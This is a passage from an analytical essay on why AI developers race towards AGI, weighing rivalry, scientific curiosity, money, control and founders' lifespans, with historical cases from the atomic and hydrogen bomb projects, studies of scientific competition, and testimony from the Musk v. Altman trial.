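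The premium depends on what developers believe about themselves, and two rivals can each believe that they are the more careful one. If both had an 80% chance of building safe AGI, neither would make the world safer by beating the other. But each could still estimate its own chance at 90% and its rival's at 70%, and hurry because it believed the world would be safer if it finished first.

Hurrying can also eliminate the safety advantage that was supposed to justify it. In Tan's model, the chance of a safe outcome rises with the time spent on safety research. If cutting that research lowered the example developer's chance of success from 90% to 70%, the premium would be zero. Below 70%, a developer that cared only about avoiding catastrophe should let its rival go first. The argument can therefore justify staying just ahead of a worse developer, but not going as fast as possible.

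### Twenty years without a rival

If a government could guarantee that only one lab would work on AGI for the next twenty years, Altman's reason from 2015 would disappear, since Google could not build it first. Musk's wish to correct OpenAI and Google would also disappear, as would Anthropic's calculated bet.

Without competitors, a lab would still need to study frontier models, but not urgently. Its own best model would be the frontier, so its researchers could study it for years without falling behind. They would eventually have to build a more capable system to find the dangers that appear only in such systems, but they could wait until they understood the one they had.

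Anthropic would also lose its main excuse for having one list of safety measures for itself and another for the industry, because it would be the whole industry. It might still be unable to carry out everything on the industry list, which is a reason to go slowly. Anthropic points out that the strongest protection against theft of its models isn't currently possible and would probably require help from national security agencies.

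The promised benefits of AGI would still be a reason for speed. Altman writes that OpenAI buys huge amounts of computing power, despite its relatively small revenue, because it believes in "a future of universal prosperity". This belief doesn't depend on a rival, though it is a flattering explanation for a company to give. In the same document he says that society and technology need time to adapt to each other, which would be easier to allow with twenty years available.

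A commenter on *Labs should be explicit about why they are building AGI*, a 2023 forum post, argues that the benefits are no reason to rush because they will still be there in twenty years. Cures would still be possible then, but at the present rate more than 1.2 billion people would die in the meantime. Fear of someone worse getting there first would give a lab no further reason to hurry while it was guaranteed to have no competitor. When that guarantee was about to run out, the lab would again want to finish before anyone else could start.

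In a comment on *Core Views on AI Safety*, a reader asked Anthropic whether it would follow if OpenAI and DeepMind shut down or slowed their progress towards AGI. The reader also asked whether Anthropic would still want to achieve AGI if everyone else dropped out, or whether it was at the frontier only to keep its research up to date. Anthropic doesn't seem to have replied there.

The closest thing to an answer is Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), which discusses AI systems that could design their own successors. Anthropic wrote that an effective slowdown would probably be good, but that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it let the least cautious developers catch up. Its conditions, which the Council on Foreign Relations quotes in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, were strict. Well-resourced labs in several countries would have to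 stop on the same terms, and each would need to verify that the others had stopped.

This suggests that Anthropic would welcome a slowdown if its rivals slowed too. It doesn't settle whether the company would still want to build AGI, or how soon, if those rivals were gone for good.

*Labs should be explicit about why they are building AGI* proposes that labs make a statement that includes the words "We wish we didn't have to do this" and lists observable changes in the world that would make them consider stopping. A lab that is building AGI only because it fears a worse developer would get there first should find this easy to sign. One commenter doubted that the labs wish they didn't have to build AGI.

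### When a new rival might appear

No government could guarantee twenty years without a rival. Computing gets cheaper, ideas leak, and staff leave to found competitors, as Amodei did. On this view, even a lab far ahead of everyone would have someone worse to fear, so the motive would never go away.

A rival that might appear is a much weaker reason to hurry than one that certainly will. Tan's saviour premium assumes that the rival will deploy AGI if the developer doesn't. Suppose instead that the rival would do so with probability *p*. The probability of catastrophe is then *p*(1 − π_rival) if the developer holds back and 1 − π_self if it deploys. With the earlier figures, these are 0.3*p* and 0.1, so going first lowers the risk only if *p* is more than one third. If the chance of a new rival were 10%, the risk would be 3% from holding back and 10% from deploying. A developer that held back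 could also change its mind if a rival did appear.

How long a newcomer would need to catch up also matters. Tan argues that if reliable monitoring showed that a rival could not deploy AGI for a long time, the leader could behave like a monopolist and put safety first. A lab with a five-year lead could spend most of it on safety research and still finish ahead. If that research reduced the remaining risk by 10% a year, a 30% risk would fall to about 18% after five years and about 4% after twenty.

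However, the leader has to know roughly how long its lead is, which requires knowing who is behind it. In a forum discussion of *When AI Builds Itself*, one critic responded to Anthropic's warning by asking which less cautious actors it meant. A lab that can't answer that question can't judge how long it can wait without losing its lead, and a vague fear of unknown competitors could justify almost any pace.

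Monitoring also has a drawback if the rival is close behind. Tan warns that a developer who sees the leader about to finish may rush out an unsafe system to avoid losing everything. A newcomer several years behind wouldn't pose this risk because it would have no system to release.

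## Scientific curiosity: from the atomic bomb to neural networks

Even without rivals, a lab's scientists may want to know whether AGI is possible. Some people go further and claim that scientists will pursue any problem they think they can solve, whatever the consequences. If so, a sole developer would keep working towards AGI for as long as its researchers could see a way forward.

The usual evidence for curiosity as a motive is a remark by J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who directed the Los Alamos laboratory, which designed the first atomic bombs. He said that when scientists see something "technically sweet", they go ahead with it and argue about what to do with it only once it works. He added that the atomic bomb had been developed this way, but he was explaining why he had stopped opposing the hydrogen bomb.

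### The hydrogen bomb design of 1951

Oppenheimer was speaking in 1954, at a hearing on whether he should keep his security clearance. The full record is in the Department of Energy's *J. Robert Oppenheimer Personnel Hearings Transcripts*. Critics had accused him of obstructing work on the hydrogen bomb, which fuses light atomic nuclei and can be a thousand times as powerful as the bomb that destroyed Hiroshima. In October 1949 he and his colleagues on the government's scientific advisory committee had advised against building it, but by 1951 he no longer objected.

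*In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer* (Polenberg, 2002) reprints Oppenheimer's explanation of how a better design made the hydrogen bomb harder to oppose. He called the 1949 design "a tortured thing" that made little technical sense, so people could argue that they didn't want the bomb even if they could have it. The 1951 design was "technically so sweet that you could not argue about that". Between those years, the physicist Edward Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam had found a way to use radiation from an atomic bomb to compress the fusion fuel before igniting it.

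This explanation suited Oppenheimer because his loyalty was in question and a technical reason for changing his mind was the safest one to give. The arms race also makes it hard to tell how much the design mattered. By 1951 the Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb and American soldiers were fighting in Korea, so he might have dropped his opposition anyway.

Even if he was being completely honest, he was describing when scientists stop objecting to a project, not how fast they then work.

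### Hinton's use of the remark

The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton applied Oppenheimer's idea to AI. He did much of the early work on neural networks, programs that learn from examples by adjusting the connections between many simple units. All of today's leading models are built on them. *The Doomsday Invention*, a 2015 New Yorker article by Raffi Khatchadourian, describes Hinton telling Bostrom that he expected governments to use AI to terrorise people. When Bostrom asked why he still did the research, Hinton replied that he could give the usual arguments, but the truth was that the prospect of discovery was "too sweet".

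This is unusually good evidence of motive, because it made Hinton look worse than the usual arguments would have. But he also thought at the time that human-level AI was decades away, so the danger seemed much further off than the discovery.

When Hinton left Google in 2023, he told The New York Times that he used to paraphrase Oppenheimer when people asked how he could work on something so dangerous, but no longer did. He had also stopped believing that the danger was 30 to 50 years away. For him, at least, curiosity seems to have outweighed the risk only while he thought it was distant. He was 75 by then and had already made his discoveries, so giving up the excuse was easier for him than it would be for a researcher of 30.

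His more recent account of the field is less dramatic. In *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies aren’t concerned with the AI endgame*, a version of which first ran in August 2025, Rogelberg (2026) quotes him as saying that researchers work on "little goals", such as getting a computer to recognise what is in an image, and don't begin by asking what will happen to humanity. He also said that the companies' owners want short-term profits.

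The scientists Oppenheimer describes see the moral question and put it off until the machine works, while the researchers Hinton describes hardly notice it because they are absorbed in the next small problem. Hinton's account seems more believable as a description of several thousand people at work. It also suggests that removing competition wouldn't by itself make them stop and think, since the work itself distracts them. But if Hinton is right about the owners, the researchers' curiosity may have little to do with how much the company spends or how soon it wants results.

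Hinton's career is an example of curiosity without much money. He started working on neural networks in the 1970s and continued through long periods when most of the field thought they were a dead end. They took off around 2012, once researchers had fast graphics chips and large collections of images to use for training, and Google bought his company the following year. Curiosity sustained the research for forty years, but progress was slow for most of that time.

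### Los Alamos after the German threat disappeared

Los Alamos is the closest historical equivalent to a test in which the rival disappears halfway through. Many of its scientists had joined because they feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. In late 1944, the American intelligence mission Alsos reached Strasbourg and found evidence that Germany had no large-scale bomb project, according to The New York Review of Books.

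The Polish-born physicist Joseph Rotblat heard the news from James Chadwick, who led the British scientists at Los Alamos. Rotblat had joined to deter Hitler from using a bomb, so he asked to leave, and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. In *Retrospective*, Holdren calls him the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds once it was clear that Germany would fail.

Everyone else carried on. They tested a bomb less than seven months later, in July 1945, and the United States dropped two on Japan in August. Oppenheimer testified in 1954 that the laboratory had never worked harder to speed things up than between the surrender of Germany, the original rival, and the bombing of Japan.

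In *Rotblat Account*, an extract from his 1985 essay, Rotblat asks why his colleagues stayed. The reason he heard most often was "pure and simple scientific curiosity". They wanted to see whether their calculations were right, and thought the debate about using the bomb should wait until after the test. Others believed the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and some agreed with Rotblat but feared for their careers.

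Rotblat was recalling conversations from forty years earlier, though people sometimes cite his account as if he had surveyed the laboratory. Once he had decided to leave, security officials forbade him to discuss his reasons. He was also describing only the scientists with a social conscience, whom he considered a minority. He thought the majority had no moral scruples and were content to let others decide how to use their work.

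Richard Feynman, who worked at Los Alamos as a young physicist, said in a BBC interview broadcast in 1981 that he had joined the bomb project because of the danger from Germany. When Germany was defeated, he said, "not the singlest thought" came to him that he should reconsider, and he called this immoral. In another recollection, quoted on the site Quotewise, he says that he and the others started for a good reason, then found the work a pleasure and stopped thinking.

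Rotblat's curious colleagues knew there was a question about whether to continue but wanted to see the result first, while Feynman was enjoying himself and never asked whether to continue. Both attitudes would keep a lab going after its rivals had disappeared, but Feynman's kind of absorption requires a project that is already under way. That absorption matters if every rival disappears today, and much less if only one organisation had ever tried to build AGI, because something else would have had to start the work.

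In *Oppenheimer's Farewell Speech*, a November 1945 talk to the Los Alamos scientists, Oppenheimer lists motives for building the bomb. He says that the fear of an enemy bomb "wore off a little" as victory became certain. He also mentions curiosity, a sense of adventure, and the political argument that the world should know what was possible and deal with it. Then he sets these aside and calls the work "an organic necessity", adding, "If you are a scientist you cannot stop such a thing."

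### Other reasons why the bomb project continued

Germany was only one of the enemies. The war with Japan lasted until August 1945, so a physicist who wanted to save soldiers' lives had as much reason to hurry in June 1945 as in the previous year. The project's managers also had the Soviet Union in mind. Rotblat recalls General Leslie Groves, the head of the atomic bomb project, saying over dinner in March 1944 that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets.

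The project also had momentum. It cost about $2 billion and employed more than 100,000 people, most of them building and running factories to make uranium and plutonium for the bombs. Those factories began to deliver enough material only in 1945. Some of the haste at Los Alamos that year came from finally having enough material, and would have come whatever had happened in Germany.

Secrecy also weakens the test. The New York Review of Books reports that officials threatened Rotblat with arrest if he told his colleagues why he was leaving, so many of them may not have known in December 1944 that the German bomb was a false alarm. Their failure to resign that winter is therefore weak evidence of how they would have reacted if they had known. But by May 1945 everyone knew that Germany had surrendered, and still nobody followed him.

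Los Alamos is therefore good reason to doubt that a large project stops when its original justification disappears. It is weaker evidence that curiosity is enough to sustain one, because the scientists also had a war to fight and a very large budget throughout. After 1945, the same scientists had another fascinating problem to work on in peacetime.

### The hydrogen bomb before the Soviet test

Physicists discussed a hydrogen bomb, which they called the Super, as early as 1942. *In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989), a history of the bomb based on government files and private letters, describes Teller as its most consistent supporter.

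The original idea for the Super, as the hydrogen bomb was known, was to fuse deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, which requires a temperature of hundreds of millions of degrees. By February 1944 the Los Alamos theorists worried that the fuel would lose heat too quickly to reach that temperature. Adding tritium, a still heavier form, would make ignition easier, but tritium was extremely hard to produce. The laboratory gave the Super a low priority for the rest of the war. Teller spent almost all of the last year of the war on it anyway, while most of his colleagues worked on the atomic bomb.

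In September 1945 a panel of four leading physicists, including Oppenheimer and Enrico Fermi, advised the government not to develop the Super. One of them, Arthur Compton, wrote that the panel would rather lose a war than win it by using such a weapon. Developing it would have required a good deal of basic physics, and Galison and Bernstein add that many physicists longed to create on Earth a reaction that had previously happened only in stars. Galison and Bernstein see the panel's advice as a rejection of the "scientific imperative", the principle that scientists must always try to discover what they can.

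Just over a month later, Oppenheimer told his colleagues that a scientist cannot stop such a thing, although he had recently signed a recommendation to stop one. He may have meant only that nobody could have stopped the atomic bomb, but then his rule has at least one large exception, which he helped to create by signing that recommendation.

Norris Bradbury, who succeeded him as director of Los Alamos, was openly curious. He told the staff in October 1945 that someone, someday, had to know whether a Super was feasible, and that another test explosion might even be "FUN". But he was content not to live to see the answer, and said that building one "couldn't happen in our time".

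Teller was disappointed by the slow programme and left for the University of Chicago. He returned in April 1946 for a conference that concluded the Super would probably work. The government's advisory committee nevertheless kept it at a low priority in March 1947, and Oppenheimer didn't expect scientists to know whether it was possible until some time between 1952 and 1967.

Teller later listed the senior physicists who worked on the Super between 1947 and 1949. Robert Richtmyer spent eight months on it, Teller himself about two, and Lothar Nordheim one. That comes to about 11 months of senior scientists' time in up to three years. Two or three assistants also did calculations for a year.

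The others were still curious. Ernest Lawrence, who ran the radiation laboratory at Berkeley, was busy with particle accelerators and paid little if any attention to the Super. His colleague Luis Alvarez also went back to nuclear research. Scientists who are free to choose will often choose a different interesting problem, which is evidence against the view that a sole developer's researchers would all rush towards AGI because it is interesting.

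By August 1949 even Teller had given up hope of a vigorous programme to develop the hydrogen bomb, then called the Super. On the 23rd he put it last on his list of topics for a meeting about weapons.

### The hydrogen bomb after the Soviet test

In September 1949 an American plane over the North Pacific picked up radioactive debris from the first Soviet atomic bomb. By 10 October Lawrence and Alvarez were in Washington, urging politicians to back the Super, the proposed hydrogen bomb. Alvarez recalled the physicist Isidor Rabi telling them that they had been playing with their cyclotron and nuclei for four years and it was time to get back to work. On 13 October Teller wrote that the United States must develop the Super "at the earliest possible time" or establish that it was not feasible.

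The physics hardly changed in the seven weeks between Teller's two documents. On 21 October Oppenheimer wrote to the chemist James Conant, in a letter that Polenberg reprints, that as far as he could tell the Super was technically "not very different" from what it had been more than seven years before. Its design, cost and military value were still unknown, he wrote, but the climate of opinion had changed.

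On 31 January 1950, after a seven-minute meeting, President Truman approved a hydrogen bomb programme that his advisers expected to cost $100 million to $200 million. Over four years, scientific interest had led senior physicists to spend only a few months working on the bomb. News of the Soviet atomic test led to a national programme in about four months.

This is the best evidence that curiosity alone doesn't produce speed, but it is complicated by the fact that the Soviet Union was already a rival of sorts before 1949. Galison and Bernstein think the Cold War probably explains why Fermi changed his mind and supported the Super in 1947, and Los Alamos had assumed in its planning that the Soviets would have an atomic bomb by 1952. If anything, the scientists' lack of haste is more striking because a future competitor was already likely.

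A more serious difficulty is that the scientists weren't paying for the work. In April 1946 the United States had only about nine atomic bombs, and the Super would have competed with the atomic bomb programme for physicists and for time in the reactors that made tritium. Some officials and scientists also had strong moral objections. Teller was as eager in 1947 as in 1950, but he had no budget. The history is therefore at least as much evidence about what governments will fund as about what scientists want. A sole AGI developer with a rich and impatient owner would be in a very different position from Teller.

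Money didn't immediately speed up the work either. In *Testimony in the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, a witness said that there was no clear technical plan when Truman made his decision, and that adding people would not have sped up progress before early 1951. Then Teller and Ulam found the new design, and the first full-scale test followed about twenty months later, in November 1952. Rivalry supplied the money, but the project still needed the idea, and Teller had been thinking about the problem since 1942, mostly without much encouragement.

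### Speed or persistence

Teller, Bradbury and the young Hinton were all persistent, but none of them made fast progress on curiosity alone. In a smaller example, Feynman's *Los Alamos From Below* describes how he learned to open his colleagues' safes because he couldn't leave a secret alone. He had no competitor and wasn't paid for it, and he succeeded after about two years of practising in odd moments.

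Two studies help explain how curiosity affects people who already have a budget. In *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004), the economist Scott Stern studied biologists who were finishing postdoctoral posts and had more than one job offer. He compared the offers each person received, because the best candidates tend to get both more freedom and more money, so comparing different people would hide any trade-off between the two. Jobs that let biologists pursue and publish their own research paid roughly a quarter less than those that did not.

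Someone who gives up a quarter of their salary for this freedom evidently values either research for its own sake or the reputation that comes from publishing it, which is closer to ambition. Neither motive requires the employer to have a rival. But these biologists accepted lower salaries so that they could choose their own questions, and a company in a hurry wants its researchers to work on the company's question. This taste for science could therefore make researchers cheaper to hire but harder to direct.

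In *What Makes Them Tick?* (2010), Henry Sauermann and Wesley Cohen studied more than 1,700 scientists and engineers with doctorates, comparing how much each cared about various features of a job with how many patent applications each had recently made. Those who cared about intellectual challenge, independence or money had made more applications, while those who cared about job security or responsibility tended to have made fewer.

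People who worked longer hours also had more patents, but hours explained little of the link between motives and output. Curious people seem to have got more done per hour, perhaps because they chose better problems or thought harder about them, and that would speed up research. The study doesn't establish that curiosity caused the difference, and it is weak evidence about a world without competitors, since most companies that do research have some.

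On this evidence, curiosity can speed up a project that somebody has already decided to fund. The effect may be stronger for a sole developer. Frontier labs keep many of their methods secret because rivals would copy them, and scientists dislike secrecy. Oppenheimer's panel warned in June 1945 that scientists would leave nuclear research, or give it "only the poorest part of their efforts", if they couldn't work openly. A lab with no current or future rival could let its researchers publish almost everything that wasn't dangerous in itself.

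Curiosity can also slow development down. Much of the work of improving AI models is collecting data, fixing software and running larger versions of methods that already work. Someone who wants to understand intelligence might prefer to spend two years finding out why the present model behaves as it does. A manager at a company with competitors can tell that person that the company will lose if it waits, but a sole developer's manager would need another argument.

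In the earlier inequality, a lone developer hurries if *b* > *c*. Curiosity probably does more to make a developer overlook *c* than to raise *b*. Researchers absorbed in their work, as Feynman was, never compare the value of getting the answer this year with the danger of a disaster, though they wouldn't think the answer worth one. If so, someone whose job was to ask about the danger could make a real difference at a lab without rivals, but much less of a difference at one that believed it was in a race.

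### Hassabis and science as a reason for AGI

Hassabis gives science as his reason more often than any other founder of an AI lab. He told the World Economic Forum in 2026 that he had been "sort of obsessed" since childhood with understanding the universe, and that AI should be the ultimate tool for doing so.

Hassabis was curious, but he also wanted to move quickly. In Fortune's *How Demis Hassabis is leading Google through an innovator’s dilemma* (2026), he says that he and his colleagues wanted DeepMind to be the first company to build AGI. Google bought the company in 2014 for about $500 million. He says he knew they were in some ways underselling it, but Google had enormous computing power and he thought joining it would accelerate progress. He also says that for about a decade he has worked a second shift from 10 p.m. to 4 a.m., which he uses for research and creative thinking.

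This is the strongest example of a scientific motive for moving fast, and it dates from a time when DeepMind had few rivals. However, Hassabis was speaking twelve years after the sale, as a senior Google executive. He also wanted to be first, so he was seeking priority as well as knowledge.

He has also said that if he had had his way, AI would have stayed in the laboratory longer, and he would have built more systems like AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, and perhaps cured cancer. He was talking about the launch of ChatGPT in 2022, which pushed Google into releasing products quickly, and his complaint is mainly about how early AI was released rather than how fast it was developed.

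Competition also seems to have changed what Hassabis's researchers worked on. DeepMind had become famous for separate projects on games and proteins. In 2023 Google merged it with its other main AI group because, Hassabis told Fortune, even Google didn't have enough computing power for two frontier projects. The combined group concentrated on a single general model, Gemini. Without competition, Hassabis might have spent more of the computing power on biology. Patients might have benefited, and AGI would probably have come later.

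But Hassabis is also curious about physics and consciousness, and he wants to use AGI to study them. A scientist who only wants to know how intelligence works can enjoy the search however long it takes, but Hassabis can't use AGI on his other questions until it exists. This gives him a reason to hurry that Feynman didn't have when he cracked safes, though the reason weakens each time a narrower program like AlphaFold answers one of those questions first.

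## Personal ambition: wealth, control, fame and a founder's own lifetime

Hassabis wanted DeepMind to be the first company to build AGI. A sole developer would be first whether it finished in 2030 or 2060, so wanting to be first, or to stay ahead of other labs, would give it no reason to hurry.

A founder with no rivals could still want a fortune, control over a powerful technology, a lasting name or a longer life. A longer life is the most urgent of these, because a cure that arrives after the founder's death comes too late to help them. A lasting name is less urgent, but a founder who dies or retires before AGI arrives may lose the credit to whoever is in charge by then.

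A founder can make a fortune even if AGI never arrives, because investors will pay for the prospect of it. In May 2026, Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, owned a stake in the company worth nearly $30 billion while it was still working towards AGI. Someone who wants that kind of wealth needs to show investors progress, which isn't quite the same as building AGI as early as possible.

### Brockman's diary

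Brockman disclosed his stake at the trial of *Musk v. Altman*, which Musk filed in 2024. Musk had given about $38 million to OpenAI when it was a nonprofit, and he accused Altman and Brockman of turning it into a business to enrich themselves. Musk's lawyers obtained Brockman's private diary. TechCentral.ie's *Musk ‘was going to hit me,’ OpenAI executive says at trial* (2026) quotes Brockman calling the entries "never meant for the world to see", so they are better evidence of his motives than anything he wrote for publication.

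In August 2017, OpenAI's founders were deciding whether to give Musk complete control or to raise money as a for-profit company without him. Brockman wrote in his journal that this was their only chance to get away from Musk, and then asked, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" Sherwood News' *OpenAI President Greg Brockman wanted a billion dollars* (2026) reports that Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, read this aloud and asked why Brockman hadn't since given the other $29 billion to OpenAI's nonprofit. Brockman also admitted that he never made a $100,000 donation he had promised in 2015. The Republic quotes another 2017 entry, in which he wrote that "making the money for us sounds great and all".

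Brockman testified that "compensation was certainly secondary to the mission", according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman grilled about his $30B personal stake* (2026). He added that when he received his stake in 2018, nothing suggested that OpenAI would ever make much money. He may well have been sincere, but compensation was still a motive even if it was secondary. He had at least imagined making a lot of money, since he had wondered in 2017 how to reach $1 billion.

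OpenAI's lawyers objected that Musk's side had picked a few damaging lines out of hundreds of pages. They had a point about the most notorious one. The Next Web's *Musk tried to settle the OpenAI case two days before trial* reports that Brockman called his commitment to the nonprofit "a lie". In the longer extract in OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026), Brockman writes that he doesn't want to promise such a commitment, because if they became a for-profit company three months later, "then it was a lie". But OpenAI also chose its extracts, and it did not reprint the entry about $1 billion.

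The court never settled the question of motive. In January, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers let the case go to trial, partly because Brockman's notes "could be read to suggest that Brockman intended to deceive" (Finviz, *The Idea Of Elon Musk 'Under Oath' Excites Sam Altman*). In May, after two hours of deliberation, the jury decided unanimously that Musk had sued too late, and the judge agreed and dismissed his claims (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). Musk said he would appeal (Washington Examiner, *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*).

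Even if Brockman wanted to be a billionaire, it doesn't follow that this made OpenAI go faster. He asked his question while deciding who should run the company, and in November 2017 he wrote that "right now more dollars wouldn't make us move faster". He thought OpenAI needed at most $150 million for the following year. He wasn't free of competitors either. In the same entry, he worried about what would happen if Musk started a competing project.

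Money became far more important later. Brockman testified that OpenAI's yearly spending on computing power had grown from $30 million in 2017 to $50 billion, which no charity could have paid. The wish for wealth could therefore have sped up development indirectly, by making the founders more willing to choose a kind of company that could raise such sums. But a founder who cared only about the mission might have made the same choice, and OpenAI maintains that its founders made it for that reason. Separating the two motives would require a case where getting rich and going fast called for different decisions, and the published extracts don't contain one.

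Altman, by contrast, told the court that he owned no direct stake in OpenAI, only an indirect interest through Y Combinator, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* adds that he has holdings in several companies that do business with OpenAI, including a large one in the fusion company Helion. He evidently cares somewhat about money, but if it were his main reason for building AGI, he would presumably have taken shares in OpenAI. His main motive is therefore probably mission, control or fame, but we can't tell which from his finances.

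### Control at the expense of speed

OpenAI's founders had to choose between control and speed in their 2017 negotiations. According to OpenAI, Musk demanded full control and a majority of the shares, and said he wanted to accumulate $80 billion for a self-sustaining city on Mars. Altman testified that the other founders asked Musk what would happen to his control when he died. Altman recalled Musk replying that he hadn't thought about it much, "but maybe I should pass it to my children".

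These stories come from Musk's opponents in a lawsuit. Musk testified more modestly that he was the largest backer and thought his share should reflect that. Still, in *OpenAI #16*, the blogger thezvi, who often finds Altman less than candid, considers Altman's version of the break with Musk more accurate.

Musk's wish for control didn't depend on a competitor, since he was bargaining with his own colleagues. He was also afraid of Google, which gave him a reason to compromise, but he didn't. When the others refused his terms, he left and OpenAI lost its main donor. Shivon Zilis, Musk's go-between, said that a for-profit company with him might still be possible, but not for another six to nine months. Brockman and Ilya Sutskever also turned down Musk's later proposal to merge OpenAI into Tesla, which would have given them the carmaker's money.

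Both sides gave up resources, and probably some speed, to avoid being under the other's control. Altman and his colleagues also had an unselfish reason, since they were uneasy about one man owning AGI and leaving it to his family. The mission explains Musk's priorities less well. Brockman wondered in his diary why Musk wouldn't risk his personal fortune or give up on Mars if he really believed that AGI would come first and change everything.

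A founder who wants control may well slow a project down by quarrelling with the other founders over it. Without rivals, such quarrels might last longer, because nobody would overtake the founders while they argued. But a founder who already had undisputed control would avoid these quarrels, and could use AGI's power sooner by finishing sooner.

Removing other AI labs wouldn't remove all personal rivalry. After Musk doubted that OpenAI could raise billions of dollars, Brockman wrote that success would prove "we can outperform him even at something he's great at". Brockman might still have wanted to prove Musk wrong even if Musk had stayed out of AI.

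### Why scientists fight to be first

A founder may care less about money or control than about being the person who built AGI. The sociologist Robert Merton studied this kind of ambition in *Priorities in Scientific Discovery* (1957), a paper on why scientists quarrel so bitterly over who discovered something first. Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz, for example, fought for years over who had invented calculus.

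Merton concluded that scientists' quarrels over who made a discovery first came from the rules of science rather than from vanity. He had noticed that modest scientists fought over priority too, and that bystanders with nothing to gain joined in on a friend's behalf. Once a scientist publishes a discovery, anyone may use it, so the discoverer keeps only the credit. Scientists value originality above almost everything else, and they give that credit to whoever was first.

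If Merton is right, much of the wish to be first comes from working in a profession that rewards it, and that wish could weaken if the rewards changed. A company is different because it can keep its methods secret and sell the results. But many of the people who build AI models trained as scientists and care who gets the credit.

Researchers at a lab with no competitors could still lose credit to one another. If two teams there were both close to an important result, each would have a reason to get there first, although the head of the lab wouldn't have to worry about losing the credit.

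### Protein structures and the fear of being scooped

In *Race to the Bottom*, the economists Hill and Stein (2025) measured how much faster scientists work when someone else might beat them. They studied structural biology, where researchers work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins.

They begin with a model in which a scientist decides how long to work on a discovery before publishing it. More work improves the result, but each further month improves it by less. A simplified version is enough to show what a rival changes. Let *P* be the importance of the discovery and *Q*(*m*) the quality of the work after *m* years, as a share of the best possible. A scientist who is working alone, and who discounts later rewards at a rate of ρ a year, wants to make e^(−ρ*m*)*PQ*(*m*) as large as possible. She should publish when

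*Q*′(*m*)/*Q*(*m*) = ρ,

which is when another year would improve the work by less, in proportion, than the delay takes off the reward. A possible rival adds a second cost of waiting. If she expects to lose a fraction *h* of the reward for each further year because someone may publish first, the condition becomes

*Q*′(*m*)/*Q*(*m*) = ρ + *h*.

Suppose that quality reaches 63% after one year, 86% after two and 95% after three, and that ρ is 5%. Working alone, she should publish after about three years, when quality is 95%. If *h* is 20%, she should publish after 1.6 years, when quality is 80%.

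The importance of the discovery, *P*, no longer appears in either condition. A more important problem gives a lone scientist more reason to take it on, but no reason to finish it faster. When others are free to join in, importance does cause haste, because it attracts rivals and so raises *h*. The finding that a large prize alone doesn't cause haste applies only partly to AGI, because an AI company can speed up its work by buying more computers. The larger the prize, the more it is worth spending to have it a year earlier.

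To test their model, Hill and Stein used the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of the structures of proteins and other large molecules. Each entry has dates and objective measures of quality, such as how fine a detail the experiment could detect. They estimated each project's potential by predicting how many citations it would receive, based on facts researchers would have known before starting, such as the type of protein and how many papers already mentioned the protein.

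They then compared projects at the 90th percentile of promise with projects at the 10th. The more promising projects were 60% more likely to involve a race between teams. Teams finished them more than two months sooner, and the quality was about 0.7 standard deviations lower, a substantial gap.

Important proteins might be harder to work on, which would lower the quality of their structures even without a race. In a 2024 draft of the paper, Hill and Stein looked at human proteins, which attract more competition but are on average slightly less complex than others. The human protein structures were still worse, by more than 0.2 standard deviations.

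A better test uses government-funded groups whose job was to map as many kinds of protein as possible. Only about 20% of their structures appeared in a journal, compared with more than 80% of everyone else's, so these scientists had less reason to fear being scooped. Their work on promising proteins suffered less than other scientists' work did, though it should have suffered just as much if difficulty were the whole explanation. Hill and Stein also ran an experiment that varied how much competition scientists in several fields imagined facing. Those who imagined more said they would work faster and do fewer quality checks.

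The government-funded groups are the closest thing in the study to the staff of a sole developer. They kept producing structures without a race, though they also had public money and a clear task. Competition seems to have shortened a project by about two months, partly by making the work worse. The AI equivalent of a skipped quality check would be a skipped safety test. The two-month figure can't be applied to AGI, because most biologists in the comparison had at least some possible rivals and the stakes were a journal article.

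Researchers can also fear being scooped more than the danger warrants. Hill and Stein (2023), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, found that teams who lost a race were only 2.6% less likely to publish, though they were about 20% less likely to get into a top journal. They surveyed 877 structural biologists, who overestimated both the chance of being scooped and the harm it would do, as iSchools reports. Since people hurry to beat the rivals they imagine, a sole developer would slow down only if its leaders believed they had no rivals.

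### A founder's private deadline

A founder who hopes that AGI will cure ageing needs it to arrive before they die, whether or not they have rivals. The waiting rule for the average person also applies to a founder who counts only their own survival. The table shows how the best decision changes with the years the founder has left, using the earlier assumptions that the risk starts at 50%, that safety work cuts it by about 10% a year, and that a successful launch gives people another 1,400 years on average.

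| Years left on average | Launch once risk is at or below | Wait from a starting risk of 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 14% | 13.0 years |
| 40 | 19% | 9.5 years |
| 30 | 24% | 7.1 years |
| 24 | 29% | 5.5 years |
| 15 | 40% | 2.3 years |

A founder with 24 years left to live should launch four years sooner than one with 40 years left, and accept a risk of about 29% instead of 19%. An American man of 55, Musk's age, can expect to live roughly 24 more years. Altman is 41 and Amodei is 43, so they are much closer to the 40-year case, and their own lifespans give them little more reason to hurry than the average person has.

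The founder's private gain would greatly harm everyone else. At the present death rate, launching four years sooner would save at most 250 million people who would otherwise die before AGI arrived, but the additional risk of nearly ten percentage points would mean about 760 million more expected deaths.

The formula assumes a constant yearly risk of death, which greatly affects its results. A 55-year-old man's yearly risk is actually about 0.8%, and it rises by about 9% a year. He still has 24 years left on average, but he is much less likely to die in the next few years than the formula assumes. With these figures, his best wait is about 11 years, and he should launch at a risk of about 16%. The same correction gives someone with 40 years left a wait of about 19 years and a launch at 7%. Both should therefore wait far longer than the table suggests, but the gap between their waits grows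 from four years to eight.

The calculation also assumes that AGI would stop the founder ageing as soon as it launched, that no other treatment would come along first, and that the founder alone decides. It leaves out everything the founder cares about besides staying alive. A founder who has children, or who wants the world to carry on, would accept less risk.

### What founders say about living to see AGI

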